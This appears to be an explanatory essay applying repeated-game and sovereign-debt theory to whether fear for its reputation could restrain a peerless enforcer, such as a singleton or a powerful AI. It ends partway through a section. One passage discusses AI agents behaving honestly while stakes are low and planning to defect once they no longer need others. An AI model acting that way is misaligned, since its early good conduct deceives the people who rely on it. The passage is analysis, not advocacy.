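# Reputation as a restraint on a power that has no peers

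## What would reputation have to do to restrain a power without peers?

In game theory and political economy, a reputation mechanism leads an actor to keep its promises because breaking them would lose it other people's future cooperation. Economists have studied such mechanisms mainly among sellers, borrowers and rulers, most of whom had a court above them or a competitor nearby. An actor with neither, such as a world government or an AI system strong enough to enforce a political order by itself, is a harder case.

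Suppose that such an actor, the enforcer, promises everyone who lives under it that any community may leave and take its property along. Most communities stay (the subjects) and a few go (the leavers). The enforcer commands the only force that could uphold the promise, so when a rich community departs with its ships, machines and savings, nobody can compel the enforcer to let the cargo through. Only its own interest or character could lead it to keep its promise, and the subjects have to guess at its character.

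Economists call this a commitment problem. The promise is worth making now but will not be worth keeping later, so nobody believes it. The enforcer loses too, because people who expect to lose their wealth will hide it or never create it. Greif's *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* describes the same problem in medieval Europe, where a ruler who wanted foreign trade would pledge to protect visiting merchants and then be tempted to rob them once they had come. King Edward I of England remarked in 1283 that many merchants were staying away from his country because they lacked protection, and that this harmed the whole kingdom.

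A court can usually solve a commitment problem by punishing whoever breaks the promise. Where no court has that power, the promise has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its maker finds it worth keeping at every moment. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes agreements in which no third party decides whether a violation took place or what damages it caused, and the injured side can only end the agreement. The subjects of an enforcer have even less recourse, because they still live under it after they stop cooperating.

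### A world with one power at the top

A power without peers is an actor that no court, rival or coalition can defeat or replace. The purest case is the singleton, which *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

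The definition covers good arrangements as well as bad ones. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could be a singleton. A singleton also does not have to manage daily life. Bostrom imagines a machine that almost nobody notices, which only enforces some background conditions while people pursue their own goals. A guaranteed right to leave would fit well among those conditions.

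The right to leave would also be unusual. When an ordinary state goes bad, some of its people may emigrate, other states may overtake or invade it, and more successful societies nearby may inspire reform. Bostrom points out that these protections would not operate in a bad singleton. People who left it would have no foreign country to go to, and the same enforcer could still take their property, even fifty years later. The promise would therefore have to hold after they left as well as while they were leaving.

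### Two meanings of a good name

The claim that fear for its reputation would restrain an enforcer without peers can mean two things. Reputation may be the enforcer's record, in which case its subjects respond to its past conduct, whatever they believe about its character. For example, they stop investing if it robs someone who leaves. Or reputation may be the subjects' belief about what type of enforcer they have. They don't know whether it would never rob anyone or would rob when robbery pays, so they infer the answer from what it has done so far.

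Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, distinguishes expecting an agent "to do something" from believing it "to be something". Cabral would call the first, which concerns the agent's record, "trust" and the second, which concerns its type, "reputation", but most economists use "reputation" for both. Subjects who are certain that their enforcer acts only from calculated self-interest have nothing left to learn about its type, yet it may still have a record worth protecting. This section starts with the arithmetic of the record because it needs no assumption about hidden virtue. Beliefs about type follow a different logic and can work under different conditions.

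### When honesty pays

Game theorists study records using repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice each period and can base their actions on past ones. In the running example, a community leaves each period, and the enforcer either lets it take its property or seizes the property. The remaining subjects decide how much to cooperate.

The enforcer's discount factor, δ, measures how much it cares about later periods. It is the present worth of one unit received a period from now, and it lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, 10 units are worth 9 today if they arrive next period and 8.1 if they arrive the period after that.

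Now let the subjects follow a trigger strategy, a plan to cooperate until the other side cheats and then to withdraw cooperation. They work, invest and declare their wealth so long as the enforcer has never robbed a leaver. After the first robbery they hold back for good. Three payoffs describe the enforcer's position:

- T is what it earns in each period while it keeps its word and the subjects trust it.
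- S is what it earns in the one period in which it seizes the leavers' property.
- s is its fallback payoff, which it still earns in each period after it has lost everyone's trust.

Honesty for ever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

and seizure today is worth

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs / (1 − δ).

The future looks the same from every period, so an enforcer that cannot gain by seizing today cannot gain by waiting and seizing later either, and these are the only two streams to compare. Honesty is worth at least as much when T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives the basic condition:

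δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If T = 10, S = 60 and s = 4, the condition becomes 56δ ≥ 50, so δ must be at least 0.893. By seizing the ships, the enforcer gains 50 units more today than it would by being honest, but loses 6 units in every later period. Those losses are worth 54 today if δ is 0.9, so the enforcer keeps its word, but only 34 if δ is 0.85, so it seizes the leavers' ships.

The same formula covers textbook cases. Cabral considers a seller who gets a price of 1, can save an effort cost e by shipping worthless goods, and earns nothing once buyers have left. Here T is 1 − e, S is 1 and s is 0, so the seller stays honest if δ is at least e.

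A δ of 0.893 corresponds to discounting the future at 12 per cent per period, which is not a demanding standard if a period is a year. A power that expects to last could easily be more patient than that, and Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable. Long life is the feature of such a power that most favours its subjects. The payoffs are another matter:

| T | S | s | Lowest δ at which honesty pays |
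|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 0 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 60 | 4 | 0.893 |
| 10 | 60 | 8 | 0.962 |
| 10 | 600 | 4 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 60 | 10 | none below 1 |

The larger the prize, the more patient the enforcer must be to stay honest, but enough patience will work for a prize of any size. No amount of patience is enough if the fallback payoff is as high as T, because the enforcer then loses nothing by being distrusted.

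Departing communities also differ in wealth, and the promise has to hold even for the richest. Suppose the departing community is worth 60 to a thief in half of all periods and 120 in the other half. When it is worth 120, the enforcer needs a δ of 0.948, and a figure calculated from the average prize would be too low. Cabral finds the same for a borrower whose investments do better in some years than in others. The borrower has to be able to resist running off with the money in every year, including the worst.

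### Why mistrust can last just as long

Meeting the condition does not settle what the enforcer will do, because the folk theorem, the central result about repeated games, allows many outcomes. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states its classical form. If the game goes on forever and the players are patient enough, any feasible outcome can be a Nash equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than the worst the others can force on that player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans from which no player gains by departing alone. In the proof, everyone follows the agreed plan, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the worst payoff they can impose from then on. For a patient player, this lasting loss outweighs any momentary gain.

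Reputation can sustain honest conduct but does not guarantee it, because honest conduct is one equilibrium among many, and permanent mistrust is another. Suppose the subjects expect anyone who leaves to lose everything. They bury their savings and build only what they could bear to lose. The enforcer sees that good behaviour would not change their minds, so it takes whatever it finds, which confirms what they expected. Neither side can do better by changing course alone, even at a discount factor δ of 0.99.

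*Reputation Effects* (Mailath 2007) gives the example of a firm that faces a line of customers. The firm earns 2 per period if it works hard and customers buy the expensive product, 3 if it slacks while they buy it, and 1 if it slacks and they buy the cheap one. At or above the threshold of one half given by the basic condition, the firm's average payoff in equilibrium can be anything from 1 to 2. At the bottom of that range, the firm slacks in every period and the customers never trust it. An enforcer could also be in an intermediate equilibrium, robbing every tenth community and sparing the rest, provided that both sides still do better than the worst the other could impose.

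This makes a long record somewhat less reassuring. In a repeated game where everyone knows everyone's payoffs, the game that remains after a thousand kept promises is identical to the game on the first day. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) conclude in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that the standard theory gives customers no reason to think a firm is more likely to work hard now than at the start, however often it has done so. Past conduct predicts future conduct in some equilibria and not in others. So when people say that an enforcer "has a reputation to protect", they are describing an equilibrium that its subjects are already in, and they still have to explain how the subjects got there.

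### What the condition needs from the world

Reputation can restrain the enforcer only if the enforcer has something to lose, someone is able and willing to take it away, and no round is known in advance to be the last.

The enforcer stands to lose the gap between T and s, which is 6 units a period in the example. The folk theorem has the same limit, since it covers only outcomes that give each player more than the worst payoff the others can force on them. That payoff is low for a weak ruler whom merchants can ruin by staying at home, but it may be very high for a power that controls taxation and territory, because such a power can collect by force much of what it would have gained through trust. Subjects can hurt it without being able to overthrow it, but only if they supply something it wants and cannot simply take.

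Someone must then withhold the cooperation the power needs, and its victims are badly placed to do so. They were already leaving and had little future cooperation to withhold, so the subjects who stayed would have to punish a theft that did not affect them. Greif shows that this kind of punishment can easily fail even among merchants who plan to return. When trade has grown to its most profitable volume, one merchant more or less makes almost no difference to a city's revenue. The city can therefore cheat a few merchants and lose almost nothing, even if each victim warns a fixed number of friends. It will stay honest at that volume only if it faces a threat that most of the merchants will leave together. But robbing some merchants makes the others more valuable to the ruler, who can then break up the boycott by making them believable offers.

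Fudenberg and Maskin state the general requirement that punishing must be in the punishers' own interest. The trigger strategy meets this requirement if each subject takes the theft as a sign that they will be robbed too, because a farmer who expects to be next has a private reason to stop planting. It fails if subjects conclude that the enforcer robs only leavers. Organisation could help subjects act together, but the merchants' associations were based outside the ruler's territory. No territory lies outside a singleton's control, and a singleton can by definition suppress any internal body that threatens its supremacy, though it would decide for itself whether a boycott was such a threat.

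Suppose everyone knows that round 100 ends the game. In that round the enforcer has no future to protect, so it seizes. The subjects foresee this and hold back in round 100 whatever happens before it, so the enforcer has nothing to lose by seizing in round 99. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. An ending at an unknown date does far less harm because it only lowers δ. If an enforcer would otherwise have a δ of 0.93 but sees a 5 per cent chance in each period that the game will stop, its effective δ is 0.88, just short of what the example requires.

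The last round comes when the subjects' trust stops being worth anything to the enforcer, which may be before its rule ends. Leskelä raises a related worry in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* about AI systems that bargain as equals. If the stakes rise over time and the winner may eventually wipe out the rest, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do when the stakes are high. Early good conduct is then weak evidence about later conduct. An enforcer that expects to stop needing its subjects has the same reason to behave well until then.

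## Can a good name alone make a sovereign repay?

Among borrowers and others whose promises no court can enforce, governments that borrow abroad are the most closely studied. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (Grossman and Van Huyck, 1985) treats the power to abandon commitments without answering to a higher authority as an essential part of sovereignty. One large difference between a borrowing government and the enforcer is that the government exists among other states and can use their banks. But it holds other people's money and decides each year whether to repay it.

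*Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) describes how little the law helps a sovereign's creditors. A creditor can sue in the borrower's courts, which may refuse the case, or at home, where judges often refuse because they regard foreign states as immune. A creditor who wins still has to find assets to seize. Governments rarely sent troops to collect private debts even before 1929, and by the 1930s the United States had stopped using force to collect them. Past defaults also gave lenders reason for caution. At the end of 1935, Latin American borrowers were in default on the interest on 77 per cent of their dollar loans held by Americans. Yet by 1978 private lenders had committed 161 billion dollars in long-term loans to 96 developing countries, five times the 1972 figure in nominal terms.

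### The threat of exclusion

Eaton and Gersovitz explain such lending mainly by exclusion, meaning that lenders punish a defaulter by refusing it any further loans. In their basic case, the exclusion is permanent. This is a trigger strategy like the one in the running example, with lenders in place of the subjects.

Exclusion from future loans only hurts a country that will need to borrow again. A government that plans to borrow for some years and then never again will take the loans and repudiate them once it has to pay money out. Lenders can foresee this, so they don't lend to it in the first place. But a country whose harvests sometimes fail will borrow after a bad harvest and repay after a good one, because it expects another bad harvest.

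A poor country with good growth prospects can use foreign capital, but the threat of exclusion from future borrowing gives it little reason to repay. Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Pure Theory of Country Risk*, point out that such a country eventually has all the capital it can profitably use at the going interest rate. From then on it would only be making payments, so it would lose nothing by being unable to borrow. It would default at that point, and by backward induction, lenders who foresee this would refuse the earlier loans too. Exclusion can work only if there is always some chance that money will later flow in either direction.

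Eaton and Gersovitz therefore consider a country whose income alternates between high and low. Suppose it earns 150 in good years and 50 in bad ones. It borrows 50 in each bad year at 10 per cent interest and repays 55 in the good year that follows. It then consumes 100 in bad years and 95 in good ones, so its consumption varies much less than its income.

Suppose also that a defaulter can neither borrow nor save, so it must consume exactly what it earns each year. The country is tempted to default only in good years, when payment is due. If it repays, it consumes 95 now and 100 next year. If it defaults, it consumes 150 now and 50 next year. Each pattern repeats forever, so we need to compare only one pair of years.

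Let the country have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling its consumption always adds the same amount of satisfaction, whether it starts from 50 or from 500. It repays if

ln 95 + δ ln 100 ≥ ln 150 + δ ln 50,

which gives

δ ≥ ln(150/95) / ln(100/50) = 0.457 / 0.693 ≈ 0.66.

A government with a discount factor (δ) of 0.66 values satisfaction next year about a third less than the same satisfaction now, so even a rather impatient government would repay.

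The same calculation shows how much lenders can safely offer. The gain from defaulting grows with the size of the debt, and at some point it equals the cost of exclusion. Eaton and Gersovitz call the debt at that point the credit ceiling. In the example, with interest still at 10 per cent, it comes out as follows:

| Income in good and bad years | δ | Most the country can borrow in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
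| 150 and 50 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 150 and 50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 150 and 50 | 0.66 | 50 |
| 150 and 50 | 0.90 | 78 |
| 120 and 80 | 0.90 | 19 |
| 110 and 90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The ceiling on a country's borrowing is higher when the country is more patient and when its income is less stable. A country whose income hardly varies can borrow nothing, however honest its record, because it could manage well enough without loans. Eaton and colleagues add that the ceiling is also higher when the borrower dislikes risk more, when the world interest rate is lower, and when the country has fewer ways at home to even out its consumption.

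Nobody defaults in this version of the model because well-informed lenders stop at the ceiling, but the threat of default still does harm. With a δ of 0.5, the country would like to borrow about 74 in each bad year but can get only 25 because it cannot commit to repaying more. An enforcer that nobody trusts with large sums suffers a similar loss, even if it never robs anyone.

Lenders have to carry out their threat to refuse a defaulter new loans. Eaton and colleagues argue that in a competitive market a lender earns no special profit on any one loan, so it loses nothing by refusing. But the defaulter can ask other lenders, and they must find it unprofitable to step in. Eaton and Gersovitz mention that the United States had trouble enforcing a credit embargo against Chile in the early 1970s. In the rest of the argument, exclusion from borrowing is taken to be complete and permanent, which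 is the assumption most favourable to the view that reputation works.

### Defaults that lenders excuse

Many governments borrow again after defaulting. Grossman and Van Huyck explain this by distinguishing excusable default from repudiation. In an excusable default, the borrower pays less than the contract states because times are bad, as both sides tacitly expected it would. In a repudiation, the borrower pays less than lenders expected even after allowing for bad times, and only then loses its reputation.

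On this view a sovereign loan is partly insurance, with the insurers paying out in advance. Suppose a country's income is random, with a four in five chance of 150 each year and a one in five chance of 50, for an average of 130. Each year it borrows 72.73 and invests it at 10 per cent, so it has an extra 80 the next year. The contract sets the repayment at 100. The country pays the full 100 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, so it consumes 130 either way. The lenders receive 80 on average, 10 per cent more than they lent, and bear all of the country's risk. If income were 100, the country would partially default and pay 50.

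The country is most tempted to repudiate in good years, because it owes the most then. If it repudiated in a good year, it could consume 230 at once. Grossman and Van Huyck assume that it would live only on its income afterwards. Under that assumption, a borrower with logarithmic utility needs a δ of at least 0.88 to keep to the plan. A less patient borrower faces a lending ceiling and has to bear some of the risk itself.

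Eaton and Gersovitz expected the opposite pattern, with default most likely after a run of bad years. The two claims concern different contracts. A fixed sum is hardest to pay when income is low, but if the sum shrinks in hard times, the country is most tempted to default in good years, when it owes more.

Historical data only partly support the idea of excusable default. Tomz and Wright studied 175 countries and found that output was on average 1.6 percentage points below trend when a default began, according to *Sovereign Debt*, Aguiar and Amador's (2013) review of the field. But more than a third of the 169 defaults began with output at or above trend. Forgiveness was also slow, with renegotiation taking eight years on average in a sample of 90 defaults between 1989 and 2005.

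The distinction matters for the enforcer too. It might promise to let communities leave with their property except during a famine, and its subjects might think no worse of it for holding back grain ships during one. This works only if they can tell whether the famine is real. Grossman and Van Huyck similarly assume that lenders can verify how bad the borrower's year was.

### What happens if the defaulter can save

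The argument so far has assumed that a defaulter can neither borrow nor save, but lenders who refuse to lend have no obvious way to stop someone from saving. The economists Bulow and Rogoff (1988) built an objection on this point in *Sovereign Debt*, which the *American Economic Review* published a year later. They concluded that a reputation for repayment cannot by itself support any lending to a small country.

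The country that earns 150 and 50 in alternate years can now keep a deposit abroad at 10 per cent interest. In a good year, when 55 is due, it pays its lenders nothing and deposits 45.45 instead. By the following bad year the deposit has grown to 50, the amount the country used to borrow. It makes the same deposit in every later good year.

| | Good years | Bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Repays and borrows again | 95 | 100 |
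| Defaults, cannot borrow or save | 150 | 50 |
| Defaults and saves at 10 per cent | 104.55 | 100 |

The saver has 9.55 more than the honest borrower in every good year and the same in every bad one. It gives up nothing later for a gain today, so the country will not repay, however patient or risk-averse it is.

The gain of 9.55 is the 5 in interest that the country no longer pays on each loan plus the 4.55 in interest that it now earns on each deposit. It needs no capital to start saving, because the repayment it withholds becomes its first deposit.

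In this example the country does not even need a bank. It could lock 50 in a vault in each good year, take it out in the next bad year and consume 100 every year, which is still better than 95 and 100. Patience would matter again only if the vault lost more than 9 per cent of its contents between good and bad years.

A country that starts in a bad year with nothing saved would still want a loan, because without one it has to live on 50 until its first good year. But lenders can predict that it will default when that year comes.

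In the basic condition, saving raises the fallback payoff above the reward for honesty, so no discount factor is high enough to make repayment worthwhile. This does not contradict the folk theorem, because lenders who can only refuse loans can do little harm to a borrower who can save.

### The general proof

A country can easily copy a regular cycle of borrowing and repayment with a deposit. But real incomes are uncertain, and a loan that lenders partly forgive after a bad harvest protects the country in a way that an ordinary deposit does not. Bulow and Rogoff therefore let the defaulter buy what they call cash-in-advance contracts. The country pays an investor now, and the investor later pays back an amount that depends on how next year turns out. That amount can be zero but never negative, so the investor never has to trust the country to pay.

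The model has a small country, meaning one that cannot affect the world interest rate r, and competing investors who care only about their average return. It needs three quantities:

- y is the country's output in a given year.
- W is the market value of its present and future output: this year's y, plus the expected y of each later year discounted at the rate r.
- P is the net payment that the loan agreement requires in a given year, which is negative when the country receives money. The agreement may be entirely unwritten.

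The value of the debt, D, is the expected value of all payments P from this year on, discounted in the same way. Since the country cannot pay out more than it will ever have, D can never exceed W. Let k be the smallest fraction, between 0 and 1, such that D ≤ kW at every date, however events turn out. It measures the largest debt, as a share of W, that reputation ever supports. Bulow and Rogoff show that k is zero.

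Suppose that it is not. Because k is the smallest fraction that works, the debt must at some time come close to its limit. So there is some year s in which

D_s > k(W_s − y_s),

where the right-hand side is the limit with this year's output left out. (The step takes for granted that output never becomes negligible beside the value of future output. A later proof does without that assumption.)

In year s the country stops paying its lenders. It spends

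A_s = P_s + k(W_s − y_s) − D_s

on a contract that will pay it, in the following year,

G = kW − D,

with W and D at whatever values they then turn out to have. This payout is never negative, because D never exceeds kW. The investor also earns the market return on average. Without this year's output, the value of future output grows at the interest rate in expectation, and so does the value of the debt without this year's payment. Any competing investor would therefore accept the deal. And because D_s is larger than k(W_s − y_s), the price A_s is smaller than P_s. The country has spent less than its lenders were asking for.

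In each later year t it collects G_t and buys a new contract of the same kind for

A_t = P_t + G_t − ky_t.

Its net outlay is A_t − G_t, which equals P_t − ky_t, compared with P_t under the loan agreement. The country is better off by ky_t every year, so it would have defaulted in year s. Lenders who understood this would not have lent, so an agreement with a positive k cannot be an equilibrium. Hence k is zero and D can never be positive, which means the country may have savings abroad but cannot be in debt.

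In the 150/50 example the steps look like this:

| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of present and future output, W | 1,126.19 | 1,073.81 |
| Value of the debt, D | 55 | 0 |
| Limit on the debt, kW (k = 0.0488) | 55 | 52.44 |
| Payout from last year's contract, G | 0 | 52.44 |
| Price of the new contract, A | 47.67 | 0 |
| Consumption under the loan agreement | 95 | 100 |
| Consumption after the switch | 102.33 | 102.44 |

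The debt reaches its limit in good years, so the country switches in a good year. It has no earlier contract to collect on that year, but it loses nothing because the payout in good years is zero. Under the general method, the country sets aside slightly more than the simple deposit of 45.45 and spreads the gain over good and bad years.

Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis (2017) describe the argument as arbitrage: the sovereign saves its repayments, consumes more now and reproduces its old pattern of future consumption without borrowing. The proof therefore assumes nothing about the country's preferences except that it prefers more to less. It holds whatever strategy the lenders follow, and Bulow and Rogoff note that it still holds if lenders are unsure of the borrower's tastes. So it partly covers the second meaning of a good name, as a belief about type, because a government would default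 however patient or cautious it was. The theorem does not cover a government that dislikes breaking its word for its own sake and would give up consumption to avoid it.

### What direct sanctions can support

Their second theorem brings punishment back in. Let creditors be able to reduce a defaulter's output directly, for instance by obstructing its trade. Add up the expected penalties from now on, discounted at the rate r, and call the total Π. Then

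D ≤ Π.

The proof applies the first proof's argument to the debt above Π, the part that only reputation could support, and shows that this part is zero.

Suppose creditors can reduce the income of the country in the example by 2 units in each year it remains in default. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the present value of these losses is 22, counting this year's. The country can then owe 22 in good years, so it can borrow 20 in bad ones. If it repays, it consumes 128 in good years and 70 in bad ones. If it defaults, its income falls to 148 and 48, but by depositing 20 in good years it can still consume 128 and 70. It is therefore indifferent between repaying and defaulting, and one more unit of debt would make default the better choice. To support the original loan of 50, creditors would have to be able to inflict a loss of 5 a year, which equals the interest on the loan.

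A long record of repayment does not raise the bound, and bargaining may lower it. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (1989), Bulow and Rogoff model a debtor and creditors who keep renegotiating. Carrying out a sanction wastes resources, so both sides do better by agreeing on a smaller payment, and creditors who foresee this lend less.

Bulow and Rogoff point out that creditors can go to court in their own countries and lobby their legislators. A defaulter then has to ship its goods by roundabout routes to avoid seizure, and it loses the short-term credit on which trade relies. Peruvian officials estimated that getting around such obstacles after a total default would cost 10 to 15 per cent of the value of trade. Bulow and Rogoff thought costs of this size were probably enough to explain the debts that countries did repay, which often came to only a few months' national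 income when rescheduling began. Aguiar and Amador describe the evidence since then on trade sanctions as mixed.

Bulow and Rogoff also cite historical research by Eichengreen and by Lindert and Morton, in which a country's past repayment record had little to do with its ability to borrow. They add that international loans usually fall under the law of the creditor's country. If reputation alone secured repayment, lenders should be equally happy with the debtor's courts. This shows that lenders value legal rights, but not that they value nothing else. In their recontracting paper, Bulow and Rogoff concede that reputation and sanctions each probably explain some repayments.

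### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof requires the country's future output to have a finite market value. Otherwise k would be meaningless, and a borrower might roll its debt over for ever, paying old lenders with money from new ones. In an economy that does not grow, the value is finite as long as the interest rate is above zero. In the example, a defaulter gains 9.55 in each good year at an interest rate of 10 per cent, but only about 1 at 1 per cent. At zero it gains nothing, because putting 50 aside leaves it no better off than repaying 50. Hellwig and Lorenzoni, in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* (2009), study an economy in which defaulters lose only the ability to borrow, and find that positive debt can survive there because the interest rate is low enough.

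The defaulter must also find somebody who will take its savings and pay them back. According to *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships* (Kehoe and Cole, 1996), the result requires that a government can earn the market return on savings abroad, whatever it has done in the past, and that it has only one debt relationship to lose.

Bulow and Rogoff assume that courts in the investors' countries enforce the contracts a defaulter buys. The law then protects the government as a depositor but not its creditors as lenders. If those courts also let creditors seize the deposits, the government would risk losing its savings abroad. Eaton and Gersovitz had already made this point in 1981, after Iran's experience in late 1979 showed that banks could impound a debtor state's balances. They thought that a defaulter might have to save in gold or invest in physical projects such as irrigation dams instead.

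Bulow and Rogoff accept that a defaulting country's savings could be seized, and they consider this the real reason countries don't default and start saving. But seizure is a legal sanction, so a country that repays because it fears seizure is not repaying to protect its good name. The disagreement is partly about what counts as exclusion. Each lender can refuse to lend on its own, but stopping a country from saving requires power over every bank and vault it might use, and creditors with that power would hardly need to rely on reputation.

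Bulow and Rogoff acknowledge several limits. For example, a default might damage a country's name in other dealings and set off a trade war, and that threat could support some lending. They treat this as a case of the second theorem, in which the cost of the trade war limits the debt. This keeps the theorem intact, but it concedes much to anyone who uses "reputation" in the ordinary, broader sense, and later replies to Bulow and Rogoff start from that concession.

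The argument may also fail if the defaulter cannot buy insurance that pays out in exactly the circumstances in which its old lenders would have been lenient, perhaps because a court could not verify those circumstances. Bulow and Rogoff doubt that this leaves much room for debt based on reputation, because a small country can use world markets to hedge against changes in commodity prices and foreign demand, which cause many of its troubles. They are less sure about private information. If investors cannot observe how much a country invests, a default might make them think worse of its economy and charge it more for insurance. The first theorem does not directly cover that case, but Bulow and Rogoff conjecture that their reasoning carries over.

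The most important limit on the result is that it assumes competition among investors. In the model, a new investor can provide any service the present lender provides, so the borrower loses nothing by switching. Bulow and Rogoff say it is, in some sense, the essence of the result that reputation cannot support a loan when the country gains nothing from dealing with any specific lender. If the country does gain something, the debt can be as large as the real cost of switching lenders. They thought this cost was small compared with the debts of most developing countries, which had many banks to choose from. But a power that lives off the work of its own subjects has no second population to turn to.

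## What could make a good name matter after all?

Bulow and Rogoff argue that the defaulter escapes because it can put its money in a foreign bank and be sure of getting it back. Economists who think reputation does support lending have questioned whether the bank would repay, whether the savings would earn enough, and whether credit is all a defaulter stands to lose.

### Lenders who can also cheat

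Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, point out that the bank in the proof must also keep a promise. It takes the country's money in a good year and must hand back more in a bad one, when it would gain by keeping everything. Bulow and Rogoff assume that courts enforce this promise. Kletzer and Wright remove the courts, so nobody can force a lender or a government to pay, and each pays only if what it expects to gain later makes the payment worthwhile.

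Kletzer and Wright also reject permanent exclusion as a punishment, because they don't think anyone would carry it out. After a default, the country and its lender could both gain by trading again, so they would agree to overlook the default. A punishment is renegotiation-proof if the two sides cannot find an alternative that both prefer. Kletzer and Wright's punishment meets this test because it works like a fine. The lender pays out nothing until the country has made a payment that gives the lender the whole gain from resuming their relationship, and then lending restarts. The lender has no reason to let the country off, since it could not get better terms.

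Suppose the country that earns 150 in good years and 50 in bad ones has logarithmic utility, and everyone has a discount factor (δ) of 0.909, which matches an interest rate of 10 per cent. If its lender just breaks even, the country can borrow 47.6 in each bad year, repay 52.4 in each good one and consume 97.6 every year. The table shows its consumption over time if it defaults in a good year instead of repaying.

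| | Year 1 (good) | Year 2 (bad) | Year 3 (good) | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Defaults, settles in year 3 | 150 | 50 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| Defaults, never settles | 150 | 50 | 150 | 50 and 150 in turn |

After settling, the country pays 61.1 in good years and receives 38.9 in bad ones. These terms are just harsh enough to leave it indifferent between settling and staying out forever. So a single year without loans, followed by worse terms, deters default as strongly as permanent exclusion would. The country treats a lender that fails to pay the same way.

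Bulow and Rogoff would answer that the defaulter can go to another bank, but a second bank can foresee that it won't be repaid, so it never makes the loan. Suppose it did lend the country 50 in year 2, expecting 55 in year 3. In year 3, the original lender could offer to start afresh for a payment of 54. The country would accept and pay the second bank nothing.

Deposits fail for a similar reason. A bank that no court can force to repay would return the country's savings only to keep the country as a profitable customer. But the original lender can always lure that customer away, so the bank gains more by keeping the money. The country foresees this too, so it has nowhere to save. Kletzer and Wright call the strategy "cheat the cheater" and note that medieval Maghribi traders used something like it.

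The other lenders don't have to meet or agree on anything, but they must know that the country already has a lender. Kletzer and Wright think that a loan contract no court will enforce is useful mainly because it lets other banks know who is dealing with whom. The country also has to be patient. In the example, its income is wildly unstable, which makes credit very valuable. But if output varies by only 4 per cent, the Latin American average in the 1980s, even a government that strongly dislikes risk needs a δ above 0.92 before any lending is possible, and 0.96 before loans can even out its consumption completely.

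The assumption that matters most for an enforcer is that nobody can store income. In the example, a country with a vault would again be better off defaulting, unless the vault lost more than about 11 per cent of its contents between a good year and a bad one. Cheating the cheater therefore works against a government that has to rely on others to handle its wealth, but an enforcer that kept seized ships and machines on its own territory would not need an honest banker.

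### How legal protection can destroy credit

Kehoe and Cole (1994), in *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt*, compare two extreme legal systems. Reputation can support a large amount of borrowing if bankers can default on what they owe to governments. If bankers must honour their contracts, a government's deposits are legally protected, and because of that protection reputation supports no borrowing at all.

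Kehoe and Cole explain this by how long a country benefits from a good relationship with bankers. If bankers must honour contracts, the benefit is temporary, because the 150/50 country needs a lender only until it can start saving. The benefit lasts if bankers can default, since the country then can neither borrow nor save without partners who have a reason to treat it well.

In the mechanism Hellwig and Lorenzoni describe, everyone stops lending after any participant in the market defaults. This is a much blunter threat than Kletzer and Wright's fine. Their objection to permanent exclusion seems to apply here as well, since after a collapse the former partners could all gain by starting again.

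How far real bankers can cheat governments depends partly on politics. A bank in London or New York would normally expect a court to make it return a deposit, but Iran found an exception in 1979. The more a government fears for its deposits, the more it needs its lenders' goodwill. A government whose own courts and police guard all its wealth, as an enforcer's would, is closer to the depositor whom the law protects, and Kehoe and Cole find no lending in that case.

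### Losing more than credit

A government that no longer needs loans may still want allies. In *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, Kehoe and Cole suggested that a default could damage its reputation outside the credit market. As Tomz and Wright (2012) explain in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default*, a default may signal that the government is unreliable in international affairs generally. Foreigners may then be less willing to build factories in the country or to sign trade agreements, environmental pacts and military alliances with it. Reputation here is a belief about the government's type, so a default in one relationship changes what partners expect in others.

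The enforcer in the running example already faces a spillover of this kind, from the leavers it robs to the subjects who stay.

The damage does not have to be large. In the 150/50 example, losing alliances and investment worth 5 a year would support the loan of 50 just as well as sanctions of the same size, provided the loss lasted as long as the default. An alliance against an enemy who will be gone in ten years is worth much less as security for a loan, because lenders can foresee when the government will have nothing left to protect.

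The mechanism also depends on what outsiders infer from a default. A government's military allies may not care whether it pays its bondholders, especially if they think any government would default in the same position. A default will damage their trust only if they believe the government shows the same character in all its dealings. A government may also be able to keep these dealings separate by treating allies scrupulously while it cheats banks. If it can show that it always does this, its allies will learn little from a default.

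Few researchers have tested the idea directly, but Tomz and Wright cite relevant evidence on trade. After countries default on debts to other governments, they trade less than expected given their size and distance from their partners. If creditors were imposing sanctions, trade with them should fall the most, but Martinez and Sandleris found in 2011 that trade with non-creditors fell more. A wider loss of trust could produce this pattern, but so could an economic slump in the defaulting country, which would reduce its trade with everyone.

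### When savings earn too little

Bulow and Rogoff model a small country that can't affect the world interest rate. Hellwig and Lorenzoni instead assume that every borrower in the world could default, and find that the rate falls until borrowers no longer gain by defaulting, even though defaulters can still save.

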